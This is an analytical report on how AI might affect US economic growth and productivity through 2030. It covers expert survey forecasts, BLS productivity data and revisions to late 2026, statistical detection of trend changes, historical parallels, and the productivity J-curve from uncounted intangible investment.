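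- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, including all freelance software engineers, paralegals, customer service agents and clerical workers. It compresses years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

A capability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do now. Respondents had to remember that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people used it.

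The rapid scenario comes close to AGI as this report defines it, and exceeds that definition in robotics. The table gives each group's average probability for the three scenarios and its median economic forecasts. The brackets show the median 10th and 90th percentile forecasts, so the typical respondent saw an 80% chance that the result would fall in that range.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters |
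|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% |
| Probability of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% |
| Probability of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% |
| GDP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) | 2.5% (1.2–4.4) | 2.5% (1.0–4.0) |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 3.3% (1.2–5.5) | 3.7% (2.2–6.5) | 3.7% (2.0–6.0) |
| TFP growth a year, 2025–2029 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% |
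| The same, if progress is rapid | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% |
| Labour force participation, start of 2030 | 61.0% (57.3–65.0) | 61.3% (57.9–65.0) | 62.0% (59.0–65.0) |
| The same, if progress is rapid | 59.3% (54.7–62.3) | 60.0% (55.0–64.2) | 59.0% (54.0–63.0) |

Rapid progress adds only about one percentage point to expected growth. The United States last had a ten-year period of growth above 3.5% in 1992–2001, so 3.7% would be a boom, but not an unprecedented one. The ranges with and without rapid progress overlap heavily, so growth of 3% would be unremarkable in either case.

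Economists expected labour productivity to grow 2.0% a year to 2030, close to the recent average, but 3.2% a year if AI progress is rapid. AI experts expected 4.0% with rapid progress. The increase is somewhat larger than for TFP because labour productivity also reflects the effect of extra capital.

The labour market forecasts are even milder than the growth forecasts. Economists expected unemployment of 5% in 2030, or 6% if AI progress is rapid. For workers aged 20 to 24, they expected 9.5%, or 11% with rapid progress. They expected the share of the labour force in business and analytical jobs to grow slightly, or to stop growing if progress is rapid. Amodei's figure of 10–20% unemployment is far above the typical economist's central forecast, even for a world where AI can do the work of every paralegal and clerk. Economists expected a larger effect on labour force participation, which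 they put about 2 points lower in the rapid scenario than in the slow one.

The main results combine forecasts from AI company staff with those of 25 policy researchers, most of them from think tanks. No figure in the table covers the company staff alone, so the 3.7% is at best a diluted measure of what insiders expect.

### Why the effects look so small

The reason economists most often gave for their growth forecasts was the slow and uneven spread of AI. They pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity after they became available. Part of such a delay can come from investment that isn't counted in the national accounts. The economists also cited an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres.

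The economists' forecasts of AI use show that they expected slow diffusion. A Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis study estimated that people used generative AI in 1.3–5.4% of US working hours in late 2024. The median economist expected the share to be 10.1% at the start of 2030, and only 24.2% in a rapid-progress scenario where AI outperforms most workers at no extra cost.

Five years of growth at 3.7% instead of 2.5% leaves GDP about 6% larger. Under the bottleneck formula, AI would produce that gain by making slightly under 6% of tasks free. Respondents who gave 3.7% must therefore have expected firms to use only a small part of what AI could do, or expected the capabilities to arrive near the end of the period. The survey's cost condition may also have lowered their forecasts, because an AI system that does a job at the same cost as a person saves its user nothing and, under Acemoglu's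 formula, adds nothing to TFP.

Some of the caution may come from the survey itself. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents could have anchored on the historical data shown prominently beside each question. The chart showed five-year growth below 5% since 1980, which could have discouraged forecasts as high as 15%. They also accept that the sample may have missed the people in industry with the most extreme views.

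The probabilities of rapid progress look out of date as well. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel put a shorter version of the survey to different people in February 2026. The median economist gave the rapid scenario 20% and the median superforecaster gave it 15%, compared with 10% for both groups in the main survey. All of these people answered before the autumn's results in mathematics. Both groups' median growth forecast was still 2.5%, so people who thought rapid progress more likely did not expect noticeably more growth.

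The panel's 51 computer scientists were an exception. They expected growth of 3.0% to 2030, or 5.0% if AI progress was rapid, and a quarter of them forecast 9.3% or more in the rapid scenario. People who work closely with the technology seem readier to believe it will change the economy quickly, perhaps because they understand it better or because they know less about how slowly firms change.

### Whether the disagreement is about AI or economics

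Growth figures can help settle the argument about AI if forecasters' growth estimates differ because they expect different progress in AI. If the dispute is over what capable AI would do to the economy, the figures mostly test that instead. Cunningham compared published estimates and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Acemoglu assumed that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks in ten years, while in GATE, AI automates most tasks within two decades. With the same assumptions about AI, their growth estimates might well have been similar.

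Karger and colleagues tested this with a variance decomposition, which divides the spread in forecasts according to where it comes from. They pictured drawing a forecast at random: pick a scenario, pick a forecaster, then pick an outcome from the range that forecaster gave. Economists' forecasts of growth to 2030 varied for four reasons:

| Source of the spread in growth forecasts | Share of the total |
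|---|---|
| Each economist was unsure about growth within a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Economists disagreed about growth within a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist was unsure which scenario would happen | 4.9% |
| Economists disagreed about which scenario would happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about AI's effects was thus about fifty times as important as disagreement about its pace. The pattern was the same for AI experts (14.3% versus 0.5%) and superforecasters (10.8% versus 0.5%).

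Economists disagreed about AI progress, despite the 0.3%. A quarter of them gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it 60% or more. Their disagreement hardly affected the growth forecasts because they expected similar growth in every scenario. In a hypothetical example in the paper, the choice of scenario accounts for 89% of the spread. One forecaster gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring 8% growth, another gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%, and both expect about 2% otherwise. The example shows that the method can detect an effect of AI's pace when people believe the effect is large.

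The comparison is imperfect because Karger and colleagues merged the slow and moderate scenarios to calculate the spread, which hides disagreement about which of the two is more likely. Each scenario also combines software, research and robotics, so two economists who both assume rapid progress may be assuming different AI capabilities, and the method would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as disagreement about economics. The written explanations suggest that this second problem was not large, since those who departed from the scenario descriptions usually did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in cognitive work and slower progress in robotics.

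Both findings are probably right about the forecasts they cover. Cunningham compared papers whose estimates differ by a factor of several hundred, and only very different assumptions about AI can produce a gap that large. The survey compared people whose growth forecasts mostly fell between 2% and 3%, so its results describe mainstream opinion better than they describe the disagreement between mainstream economists and someone like Amodei.

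Cunningham's experience suggests that mainstream economists may not have thought through the extreme case. *Taking AGI Literally* (Cunningham, 2026) says that in two years of work on the economics of AI, he had never really asked what would happen if computers could do everything people do. Once he asked, he concluded that it might happen and that, if it did, "things would go bananas". Survey respondents can likewise choose the rapid scenario from a list while picturing something like better versions of today's software. But Cunningham's argument is about AI that can do everything people do, and it includes no date for its arrival. An economist could accept all of it and still forecast 3.3% growth for the years to 2030.

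### How a five-year average can hide a late start

The survey's growth question covers the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030, but the scenarios describe AI at the end of 2030. If AI surpassed most workers in the summer of 2030, the rapid scenario would be correct, but the growth period would have ended months earlier. Even if this happened in 2028, most of the period would be over by the time it affected output.

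Suppose that GDP grows by 2.2% a year from 2025 to 2028, and by 10% in 2029. Average annual growth over the five years is then about 3.7% with compounding, which is the median that AI experts and superforecasters gave for rapid progress. Steady growth of 3.7% a year gives the same average, so the forecast fits both an economy that is accelerating sharply as it enters 2030 and one that has grown at a steady, healthy rate. A forecast of 6.5%, the AI experts' 90th percentile for rapid progress, would need growth of about 26% in 2029 if the first four years stayed at 2.2%.

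For the same reason, the five-year average can't be compared directly with Amodei's figures for annual growth. A respondent who gave 3.7% might have expected nothing unusual, or might have largely agreed with him but expected the change to come late in the five years. The survey didn't collect the year-by-year forecasts needed to distinguish these views.

Two of the five years are nearly over. If growth averages 2.2% in 2025 and 2026, it will have to average about 4.7% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach 3.7% for the whole period. Each annual figure from 2027 onwards will therefore be more informative than the five-year average. An economy on the late path might still be growing at 2.2% when the 2028 figures come out in early 2029.

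## Productivity growth: the record to late 2026 and how soon a change could be detected

US labour productivity grew at an annualised rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), released on 5 November. Output per hour rose by about 0.9% during the quarter, a pace that would bring 3.6% growth over a full year. It was 2.1% higher than a year earlier. The Bureau plans to publish a revised third-quarter figure on 8 December.

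The 3.6% growth was the fastest in a year but not unusual, since three of the previous ten quarters matched or beat it. Productivity fell slightly in another of those ten.

### The record since 2019

Productivity has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, when the current business cycle began. In the previous cycle, from late 2007 to late 2019, it grew by 1.5% a year. Growth also averaged about 1.5% in 2005–2019, compared with about 3% in 1995–2004, when firms were buying computers and connecting them to the internet. The current rate is roughly midway between those two averages and equals the average since 1947.

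The extra 0.7 points a year have left output per hour nearly 5% higher than it would have been if the 1.5% rate had continued. But growth has been very uneven, as the table shows. The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics release of March 2026, and the rest come from the November release.

| Period | Output | Hours worked | Labour productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 7.6% | 5.4% | 2.1% |
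| 2022 | 2.5% | 4.0% | −1.5% |
| 2023 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 2024 | 3.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% |
| 2025 | 2.7% | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.3% | 0.2% | 2.1% |

The timing makes it hard to credit AI with the improvement. Four-quarter productivity growth was about 3.5% in the first half of 2024, when GPT-4 and its close rivals were the best models available. It had fallen to 2.1% by the third quarter of 2026, although models had improved enormously. Slow adoption could explain why better models haven't yet raised growth, but if adoption is that slow, something other than AI must have caused most of the growth in 2024.

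Total factor productivity growth also slowed, from 1.5% in 2024 to 0.8% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page. Much of the 2025 rise in output per hour therefore came from extra capital and a more skilled workforce.

### What revisions have done to the recent figures

A wrong productivity figure can stand for months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated growth for the second quarter of 2026 at 1.4%, on 6 August, and repeated that figure in its "Revised" release of 3 September. In November it raised the estimate to 2.1%, because the annual update of the national accounts had raised output. The "Revised" figure had therefore been too low by 0.7 percentage points, half the original estimate.

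The figures for the three quarters before it have changed by 0.4 to 1.6 points, two down and one up. The August column below comes from the *Nonfarm Business Sector* series on FRED, the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's data service.

| Quarter | Early estimate | As of August 2026 | As of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9% (January) | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% (March) | 1.6% | 1.2% |
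| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3% (June) | 0.8% | 1.4% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4% (August) | 1.4% | 2.1% |

Early estimates differ from November's figures by an average of almost one percentage point, ignoring direction. A change of that size would move the latest quarter's 3.6% to about 2.6% or 4.6%.

These changes affected what commentators could reasonably conclude. In March, growth in the two most recent quarters was 5.2% and 2.8%, which looked like a boom. In September, Haver Analytics, a data company, wrote that productivity gains had "lost a bit of vigor", because each of the last three quarters was weaker than the averages for 2024 and 2025. By November, BLS had raised two of those three quarters and added the 3.6% figure.

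Two annual revisions change the productivity figures. The first adjusts the count of jobs to match tax records, which changes the estimate of hours worked. In March 2026, this revision lowered hours in every quarter from the second quarter of 2024 to the third quarter of 2025 but did not change output, so measured productivity rose. Together with the new fourth-quarter figure, it raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year. The second is the annual update of the national accounts, which changes output. Together, the two revisions raised productivity growth in 2024 from 2.8% to 3.2%.

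A revision can also push different measures in opposite directions. BLS publishes separate productivity figures for nonfinancial corporations, which it calculates from companies' costs and incomes. In September, it estimated that productivity grew 2.9% in 2025 at these corporations and 2.1% across all nonfarm businesses. In November, it revised the corporate figure down to 2.1% and the broader one up to 2.3%. Anyone who had cited the corporate figure as an early sign of AI's effect would have had to withdraw the claim.

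Publication delays add to the problem. A 43-day government shutdown pushed back the first estimate for the third quarter of 2025 by two months, according to The Productivity Institute's *Q3 2025 US productivity rebounds*.

### How many years it takes to detect a change

Even perfectly accurate data would leave the underlying trend uncertain, because productivity growth varies from year to year for many reasons. The standard deviation of the five annual rates from 2021 to 2025 is 1.8 percentage points.

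An average over several years is less noisy than a single year. The usual test compares that average with the old trend. Suppose a statistician accepts a 5% chance of announcing an acceleration that has not happened, and a 20% chance of missing one that has. She then needs this many years of data:

years needed = (2.49 × standard deviation ÷ difference between the trends)²

Distinguishing a 2.5% productivity growth trend from a 1.5% trend takes 21 full years of data, while distinguishing 5% from 1.5% takes two. The number of years needed is (2.49 × 1.8 / d)², rounded up, where d is the difference between the two trends in percentage points. This gives just over 20 for a difference of 1 point and about 1.6 for a difference of 3.5 points.

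Five years is a short period for estimating a standard deviation, and this estimate depends heavily on 2022. Without that year, it would be only 0.5 points. Annual growth in 2005–2019 had a standard deviation of roughly 1 point, which is probably a better guide to an ordinary decade. The table gives the years needed to detect a change under all three standard deviations. The 3.2% and 4.0% rows use the median forecasts that economists and AI experts gave Karger and colleagues for a world of rapid AI progress.

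| New trend, compared with 1.5% | Standard deviation of 0.5 | Standard deviation of 1.0 | Standard deviation of 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 2 years | 7 years | 21 years |
| 3.2% | 1 year | 3 years | 7 years |
| 4.0% | 1 year | 1 year | 4 years |
| 5.0% | 1 year | 1 year | 2 years |

If a 2.5% trend began in January 2025, it would be detectable at the end of 2031 according to the middle column and at the end of 2045 according to the right-hand column. A modest acceleration could therefore already be under way without anyone being able to establish it by 2030. If a 5% trend began in January 2027, the figures for 2027 and 2028 would be enough to detect it even according to the right-hand column, and the 2028 figures should come out in early 2029. A very large acceleration could go undetected until 2030 only if it began later than January 2027.

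When the change in growth is small, the test result depends heavily on the start date. Growth averaged 2.5% in 2023–2025, which would just pass the 5% test if the standard deviation were 1 point. Including 2022 lowers the average to 1.5%, the same as the old trend. Starting in 2023 leaves out a bad year, but 2022 was bad partly because productivity was falling back from an earlier jump. It had jumped in 2020, when many low-wage service workers lost their jobs, and it fell as they returned. Measuring from the end of 2019 includes both the jump and the reversal, so the 2.2% average is the most reliable of the three.

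The formula makes two simplifications that have opposite effects. It treats the old trend as known, although 1.5% is itself an estimate, which makes detection look easier than it is. It also treats each year as independent of the last, but a cyclical jump often reverses, as it did after 2020, so a long average can be more accurate than the formula implies. Both effects are small compared with the gap between two years and 21.

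Amodei's figures imply a rise in productivity large enough to stand out in a single year, even against the largest revisions of the past year. If GDP grew by 5% in a year when unemployment rose from 4% to 10%, the bottom of the range he gave at Davos, hours worked would fall by about 6% and output per hour would rise by nearly 12%. With GDP growth of 10%, output per hour would rise by about 17%.

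### How late economists noticed the acceleration of the 1990s

Economists now date the last big acceleration in productivity to about the end of 1995, when annual growth rose from about 1.5% to about 3%. Hardly anyone could see it in the data at the time. Early estimates of growth in 1996 were around 1%, but the current figure is well over 2%. Alan Greenspan, the chair of the Federal Reserve, argued in September 1996 that the official statistics had to be missing some of the growth, because profits were high and prices were stable even though wages were rising. That made little sense if productivity was barely growing. His evidence was indirect, and several of his colleagues were unconvinced.

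In October 1999 the Bureau of Economic Analysis began to count business spending on software as investment instead of a running cost. This raised measured output for the whole decade and made the acceleration much clearer. Most economists accepted the change in trend in 1999 or 2000, four or five years after it began. In 2000 Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, still argued that, after adjusting for the business cycle, the acceleration was largely confined to the manufacture of computers and other durable goods. Many doubters changed their minds only when productivity kept growing quickly through the 2001 recession.

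Revisions have also lowered growth estimates. In August 2001, BLS cut its estimate of productivity growth in 2000 from 4.3% to 3.0%, which removed the best evidence for people who had concluded from the boom that growth was still speeding up.

The detection formula gives roughly the right answer for this episode. With a standard deviation of 1 point, it takes three years to distinguish 3% growth from 1.5%. Data for 1996–1998 were complete in early 1999, a little before most economists changed their minds. With a standard deviation of 1.8 points, it would have taken nine years, so the middle column of the table is probably the most realistic.

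AI's effect on productivity could be detected sooner than that of computers, because economists now look for it in every data release. In the 1990s, the best-known remark about computers and productivity was Robert Solow's from 1987, that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But close attention also produces false alarms. In January 2026, The Standard's *US third quarter productivity rises at fastest pace in two years* attributed that quarter's growth, first estimated at 4.9%, to heavy business investment in AI. The same data showed that productivity had grown only 1.9% over the year.

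### Whether the industries that use AI most have gained most

A one-point rise in national productivity growth is hard to detect, but AI might have a larger, more visible effect in the industries that use it most. According to Census Bureau surveys, these are information, which includes software and media, and professional and technical services, which include law, accounting and consulting. If AI were the main cause of faster growth, productivity should be growing faster in these industries than in others such as retail and farming.

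Official productivity figures are mixed. TFP rose in 13 of 21 major industries in 2024, led by retail trade and by agriculture, forestry, fishing and hunting, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' (BLS) *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). If AI were driving the growth, other industries would be expected to lead. In 2025, labour productivity grew by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail, but rose in only half of the 30 service industries BLS selected. In manufacturing, where AI investment has helped to raise demand for equipment, labour productivity grew by only 0.4% over the year to the third quarter of 2026.

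A longer comparison gives more support to the AI explanation. TFP added 0.3 percentage points a year more to private business output growth in 2019–2024 than in 2007–2019. Professional and technical services, which are among the heaviest users of AI, accounted for about 0.2 points of that increase. But about half of the later period had passed before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and data to 2024 largely predate AI agents. Remote work and cloud software are at least as plausible explanations.

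An industry's labour productivity can also rise just because firms buy in work they used to do themselves. In educational services, labour productivity rose by 11.3% in 2024, and BLS attributes a significant part of that to greater use of purchased services. When a college replaces its own IT staff with a contractor, its staff hours fall and its output per hour rises, even if nobody works more efficiently. Paying an AI company for work that employees used to do would have the same effect. TFP is the better measure here because it counts bought-in services as an input.

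Workers' reports fit the AI explanation somewhat better. Economists who track AI use with the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found in November 2025 that productivity had accelerated more, relative to its pre-pandemic trend, in industries whose workers said AI saved them more time. The correlation was modest, and the economists did not claim that AI caused the acceleration. Industries that adopt AI early tend to be already good at using software, which may partly explain the correlation.

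### Other things that raise productivity

The business cycle is the most familiar alternative to AI as an explanation for changes in productivity growth. In a recession, firms often cut hours faster than output, and productivity jumps. It grew by more than 3% in both 2009 and 2010, then hardly at all in 2011. The opposite happened in 2022, when firms that had struggled to find staff increased hours by 4.0% while output grew by 2.5%. Since 2024, hours have barely grown. Firms may be using AI instead of hiring, but hours also grow slowly when employers have caught up after a hiring spree, or when the supply of workers is growing slowly.

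Capital spending also raises output per hour, and data centres can do so before anyone uses the AI that runs in them. A shift towards workers with more education or experience can raise it too. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) allows a rough breakdown of growth in 2025. Capital grew by 2.7% and labour input by 1.1%. Hours grew by about 0.4%, so the other 0.7 points of labour input came from the shift in education and experience. With a weight of about 60% on labour and 40% on capital, the sources of growth in output per hour were as follows.

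| Source | Points of growth in 2025 |
|---|---|
| More capital per hour worked | 0.9 |
| A more educated or experienced workforce | 0.4 |
| Total factor productivity | 0.8 |
| Total, compared with an official figure of 2.2% at the time | 2.1 |

The second row bears on the forecasts about entry-level jobs. Suppose a firm has eight senior analysts who each produce $100 of work an hour and two juniors who each produce $50. Average output is $90 an hour. If both juniors leave and the firm doesn't replace them, average output rises to $100 an hour, a gain of 11%, although the firm produces less and nobody has become more efficient. A collapse in junior hiring would therefore raise labour productivity whatever its cause. TFP would rise much less, because BLS adjusts for workers' age and education.

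Lower immigration can raise average productivity in a similar way. Recent immigrants to the United States are more likely than other workers to have jobs with low output per hour, such as cleaning, farm work and food preparation. With fewer people in those jobs, average productivity can rise while the economy as a whole grows more slowly. Immigration has fallen sharply since 2024, which may also account for some of the weakness in hours worked.

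Even TFP doesn't isolate AI's effect. It also rises when firms use existing machines and buildings more intensively, and uncounted capital distorts it.

### Estimates of AI's contribution so far

Economists have tried three main ways of estimating how much of the acceleration in productivity growth is due to AI, and their results range from almost none to most of it.

One method is to ask workers how much time AI saves them. In November 2025, the St. Louis researchers estimated the saving at 1.6% of all working hours, including those of people who don't use AI. Using a standard model of production, they concluded from this that generative AI might have raised labour productivity by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. Over almost three years, that is up to a little under 0.5 percentage points a year, which would be about two-thirds of the difference in productivity growth between the current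 cycle and the last.

That is best read as an upper limit. A worker who finishes a report an hour early may not spend the hour on more work. People are also poor judges of the time they save. In a 2025 trial by the research group METR, experienced software developers thought AI had made them 20% faster, but they took 19% longer with it. The models in that trial are now long out of date, and current ones almost certainly save developers time, but the trial is still a good reason to distrust estimates based on workers' impressions.

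A second method starts from national productivity and attributes some of the excess over the old trend to AI. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who has long expected large gains from AI, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains were becoming visible. He estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the previous decade. He made the estimate before BLS had published a figure for the fourth quarter, when output growth for that quarter still looked strong. Output now appears to have grown at an annualised rate of only 1.0% in that quarter, and productivity growth for the year stands at 2.3%, which reduces the excess over a 1.4% trend from 1.3 percentage points to 0.9. The method also attributes to AI any excess that the economist hasn't otherwise explained, and the decomposition above suggests that extra capital and changes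 in the workforce explain a good deal.

The third is to ask firms. Nicholas Bloom and other economists surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that about 70% of firms used AI. More than 80% said that it had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. The survey was published in February 2026. Executives may not notice small savings spread across many employees, so their answers could be too low even when workers' answers for the same period are too high.

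These findings are all consistent with a gain of about 1% over three years, which would be too small for most executives to notice or for national data to confirm, but large enough for workers to remember the hours saved. AI plausibly contributed 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points a year to productivity growth up to late 2025, excluding data centre construction. Its contribution in 2026 could well be higher, because AI agents improved so much during the year, but the fall in four-quarter productivity growth from 2.8% in the first quarter to 2.1% in the third is some evidence against a sudden jump.

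AI's effect on output per hour is roughly the share of working hours in which people use it, multiplied by how much more they produce in those hours. Suppose they produce 30% more. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, the median economist expected the share of hours to be 10.1% at the start of 2030. Starting from 5.4%, the top of the range for late 2024, that would add about 1.4% to output per hour over five years, or 0.3 points a year, which is too small to detect by 2030. The same economists' figure for rapid AI progress, 24.2% of hours, would add 1.1 points a year, which is close to the first row of the detection table.

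The calculation works only while people use AI as a tool. An agent that works overnight on a task that would take a person a week uses almost none of that person's working hours, so the share of hours spent using AI would be a poor measure of the agent's output. Most of the work in Amodei's forecasts is of this kind. If agents did it on the scale he describes, output per hour could rise several times faster than estimates based on surveys of AI use.

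## The productivity J-curve and how much growth it could hide

Productivity figures can be weak even if AI is having a substantial effect, because official statistics leave some output out. Messer (2026) argues in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers* that the data won't show the AI boom until companies stop cutting costs and start building. Economists have a more precise version of this argument, called the productivity J-curve. Measured productivity first understates and later overstates the gains from a new technology, because statisticians don't count much of the investment that firms make to use it. The J-curve could plausibly hide one or two percentage points of annual growth, but not the growth of 10% or more that Amodei has described.

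### How uncounted investment distorts productivity

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2018) applies the argument to general-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers, which spread through most of the economy, keep improving and lead to further inventions. A firm that buys such a technology rarely gains much until it has redesigned its processes, retrained its staff and worked out what new products it can sell.

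Suppose an insurer takes 50 of its 1,000 staff off claims for a year to rebuild claims handling around AI. The new process is a valuable asset, but statisticians treat the 50 salaries as an ordinary running cost. They see 1,000 people handling fewer claims, so measured productivity falls. A year later, the same staff handle more claims than they did before the rebuild. The statisticians count the extra claims but not the asset that helped produce them, so they attribute the whole gain to productivity.

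Assets like the insurer's new process are intangible capital. US GDP already counts business software and research and development (R&D), so the uncounted part is mainly training, reorganisation and data preparation.

In the first version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues give a simple formula for the error, in which "intangible" means the uncounted kind:

measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (intangible capital's share of income × growth in intangible capital) − (intangible investment's share of output × growth in intangible investment)

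Growth in the stock of hidden assets makes measured productivity growth too high, because the assets help produce output but aren't counted as inputs, but growth in hidden investment makes it too low, because firms are using people and equipment to build assets that aren't counted as output. When a technology is new, firms have few of these assets and are rapidly building more, so measured growth is too low.

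In the table below, an economy with a fixed workforce and fixed equipment produces $100 billion a year. Its firms then spend four years reorganising around a new technology. Every $1 they spend on this adds 20 cents to output in each later year.

| Year | Uncounted investment ($bn) | Counted output ($bn) | Total output ($bn) | Growth in counted output | Growth in total output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
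| 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| 1 | 5 | 95 | 100 | −5.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 10 | 91 | 101 | −4.2% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 10 | 93 | 103 | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 5 | 100 | 105 | 7.5% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 6.0% | 1.0% |
| 6 | 0 | 106 | 106 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Labour and equipment don't change, so measured TFP growth equals growth in counted output. The official figures would show a slump in the first two years and a boom in years 4 and 5. True TFP growth is zero throughout, because the new assets account for all the extra output.

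In year 3, firms spend as much on reorganising as they did in year 2, yet the official figures no longer understate growth. Hidden investment lowers measured growth only while that investment is rising. If it stays high, measured GDP remains too low, but its growth rate is about right.

### Estimates for computers and software

Nobody can observe hidden investment directly, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it from share prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets cost, the difference may reflect assets that its accounts leave out. In data on listed US companies from 1962 to 2017, each $1 of R&D capital was associated with about $2.70 of market value in the simplest version of the analysis, compared with about $1 for each $1 of total assets. The researchers had no similar company data for software and computer hardware, so they assumed $10 of market value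 per $1, a little below an earlier estimate of $12 that had a wide margin of error.

The table gives the results from the revised version of the paper.

| Type of investment | True TFP level compared with official figures | Error in annual TFP growth |
|---|---|---|
| R&D | 1.6% lower at the end of 2017 | Negligible |
| Computer hardware | 3.2% higher at the end of 2016 | About 0.3 points too high by the end of the period |
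| Software | 12.4% higher at the start of 2017 | Up to about 1.25 points too low in the late 1990s, almost none in 2010, 0.3 points too low by late 2016 |
| All three | 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 | On average, 0.6 points too low in 1995–2004 and 0.3 points too low in 2005–2017 |

R&D spending has been steady for decades, so the measurement errors it causes nearly cancel out. Hardware had already reached the later part of the curve, where official figures overstate growth, while software was still in the early part.

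These corrections do not explain the productivity slowdown after 2004. Between the two periods in the last row, official TFP growth fell by 1.23 points and corrected growth fell by 1.49 points. Hidden investment was larger in dollars during the slowdown, but it concealed more growth during the earlier boom. So a large amount of uncounted investment does not by itself show that growth was fast in a period when it was measured as slow.

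The estimates also depend heavily on the assumed $10. A lower figure would shrink the corrections for software and hardware. If investors overvalue technology companies, the method counts the excess value as hidden capital.

Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective*, applied a similar method to listed companies in five countries from 2006 to 2020. They found that official figures understated US TFP growth by up to 1.6 points, a peak reached in 2019, and that most of the error came from software. The errors were much smaller in France, Germany, Britain and Japan. They also argue that the faster US productivity growth since 2019 fits the later part of the J-curve. That is speculative, because US firms were still in the investment phase when the estimates ended. If they are right, some of today's growth is the payoff from software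 investment in the 2010s and is weak evidence about generative AI.

### How long earlier technologies took

Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882. In 1899 electric motors still supplied only about 5% of the mechanical power in US factories. Many owners had replaced a steam engine with one large motor and kept the shafts and belts that carried its power to every machine. The largest gains came later, when owners gave each machine its own motor, which let them build single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. Manufacturing productivity surged in the 1920s, about 40 years after Edison's power station opened.

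Computers took somewhat less time, nearly 30 years. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that Solow's 1987 remark came about two decades into the computer era. Productivity growth accelerated eight years after the remark. They also mention the half-century of stagnant wages during Britain's industrial revolution, but that is a weaker comparison because wages can stagnate while productivity rises.

If generative AI took as long, counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022, its main effect on productivity would come in the 2050s or 2060s.

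Delayed gains are different from hidden growth, although people often use the J-curve to explain both. A factory that ran its old belts from a new motor was hardly more productive than before, and better statistics would not have shown a larger gain. The estimates for software suggest that unmeasured investment hid at most about one percentage point of growth a year in the 1990s. The long wait for computers to raise productivity was therefore probably mostly a real delay in the gains.

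An individual firm can adopt a new technology and gain from it much faster than the whole economy can, because some firms start decades after others. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026) accepts a lag of 20–30 years for major technologies, but it assumes rather than measures that a single firm incurs most of its AI adoption costs in the first 12–18 months and builds up the gains over 24–42 months.

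### What happened in factories that adopted AI

The best direct evidence on AI comes from US manufacturing. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to survey manufacturers about their use of AI in 2017 and 2021. They linked the answers to performance data on tens of thousands of businesses.

Productivity fell at first. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower TFP. A second method, designed to isolate the causal effect, gave a loss of about 44%. That figure applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the expertise, and McElheran and colleagues do not consider it typical. Even for those businesses, the estimate is so large that it is better treated as evidence that productivity fell than as a measure of how much.

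The losses seem to have come mostly from real disruption, so counting intangible investment properly would not have turned much of them into growth. Factories that adopted AI built up stocks of half-finished goods, bought more robots and cut staff. Older factories also abandoned management practices that had worked well, which explained about half of their loss.

Early adopters later grew faster on average. Among younger factories, the same increase in AI use was associated with labour productivity growth about 2% higher from 2017 to 2021. But the comparison covers only businesses that survived, and the performance data end in 2022, so McElheran and colleagues could not tell when the gains overtook the losses. The surveys also predate ChatGPT. They cover systems such as cameras that detect faulty products, which a factory has to fit into a physical production line, so software agents may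 be easier to adopt.

### The limit on hidden growth

Total output is GDP plus uncounted investment. If uncounted investment starts close to zero:

rise in uncounted investment ÷ GDP = true growth − measured growth

US GDP is roughly $32 trillion. Suppose total output really grows by 10% in a year, to $35.2 trillion, while measured GDP grows by 2.5%, to $32.8 trillion. The missing $2.4 trillion, or 7.5% of the original GDP, must all be new uncounted investment. If firms were already making $2 trillion of uncounted investment a year, that investment would have to rise by $2.6 trillion, because the 10% growth would apply to a total of $34 trillion.

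The output of 12 million average American workers is worth about $2.4 trillion a year. Bounfour and colleagues cite data that put US intangible investment at 16.3% of value added, or about $5 trillion a year at today's GDP. Hidden investment would therefore have to rise by $2.4 trillion within a year, which is nearly half of all US intangible investment.

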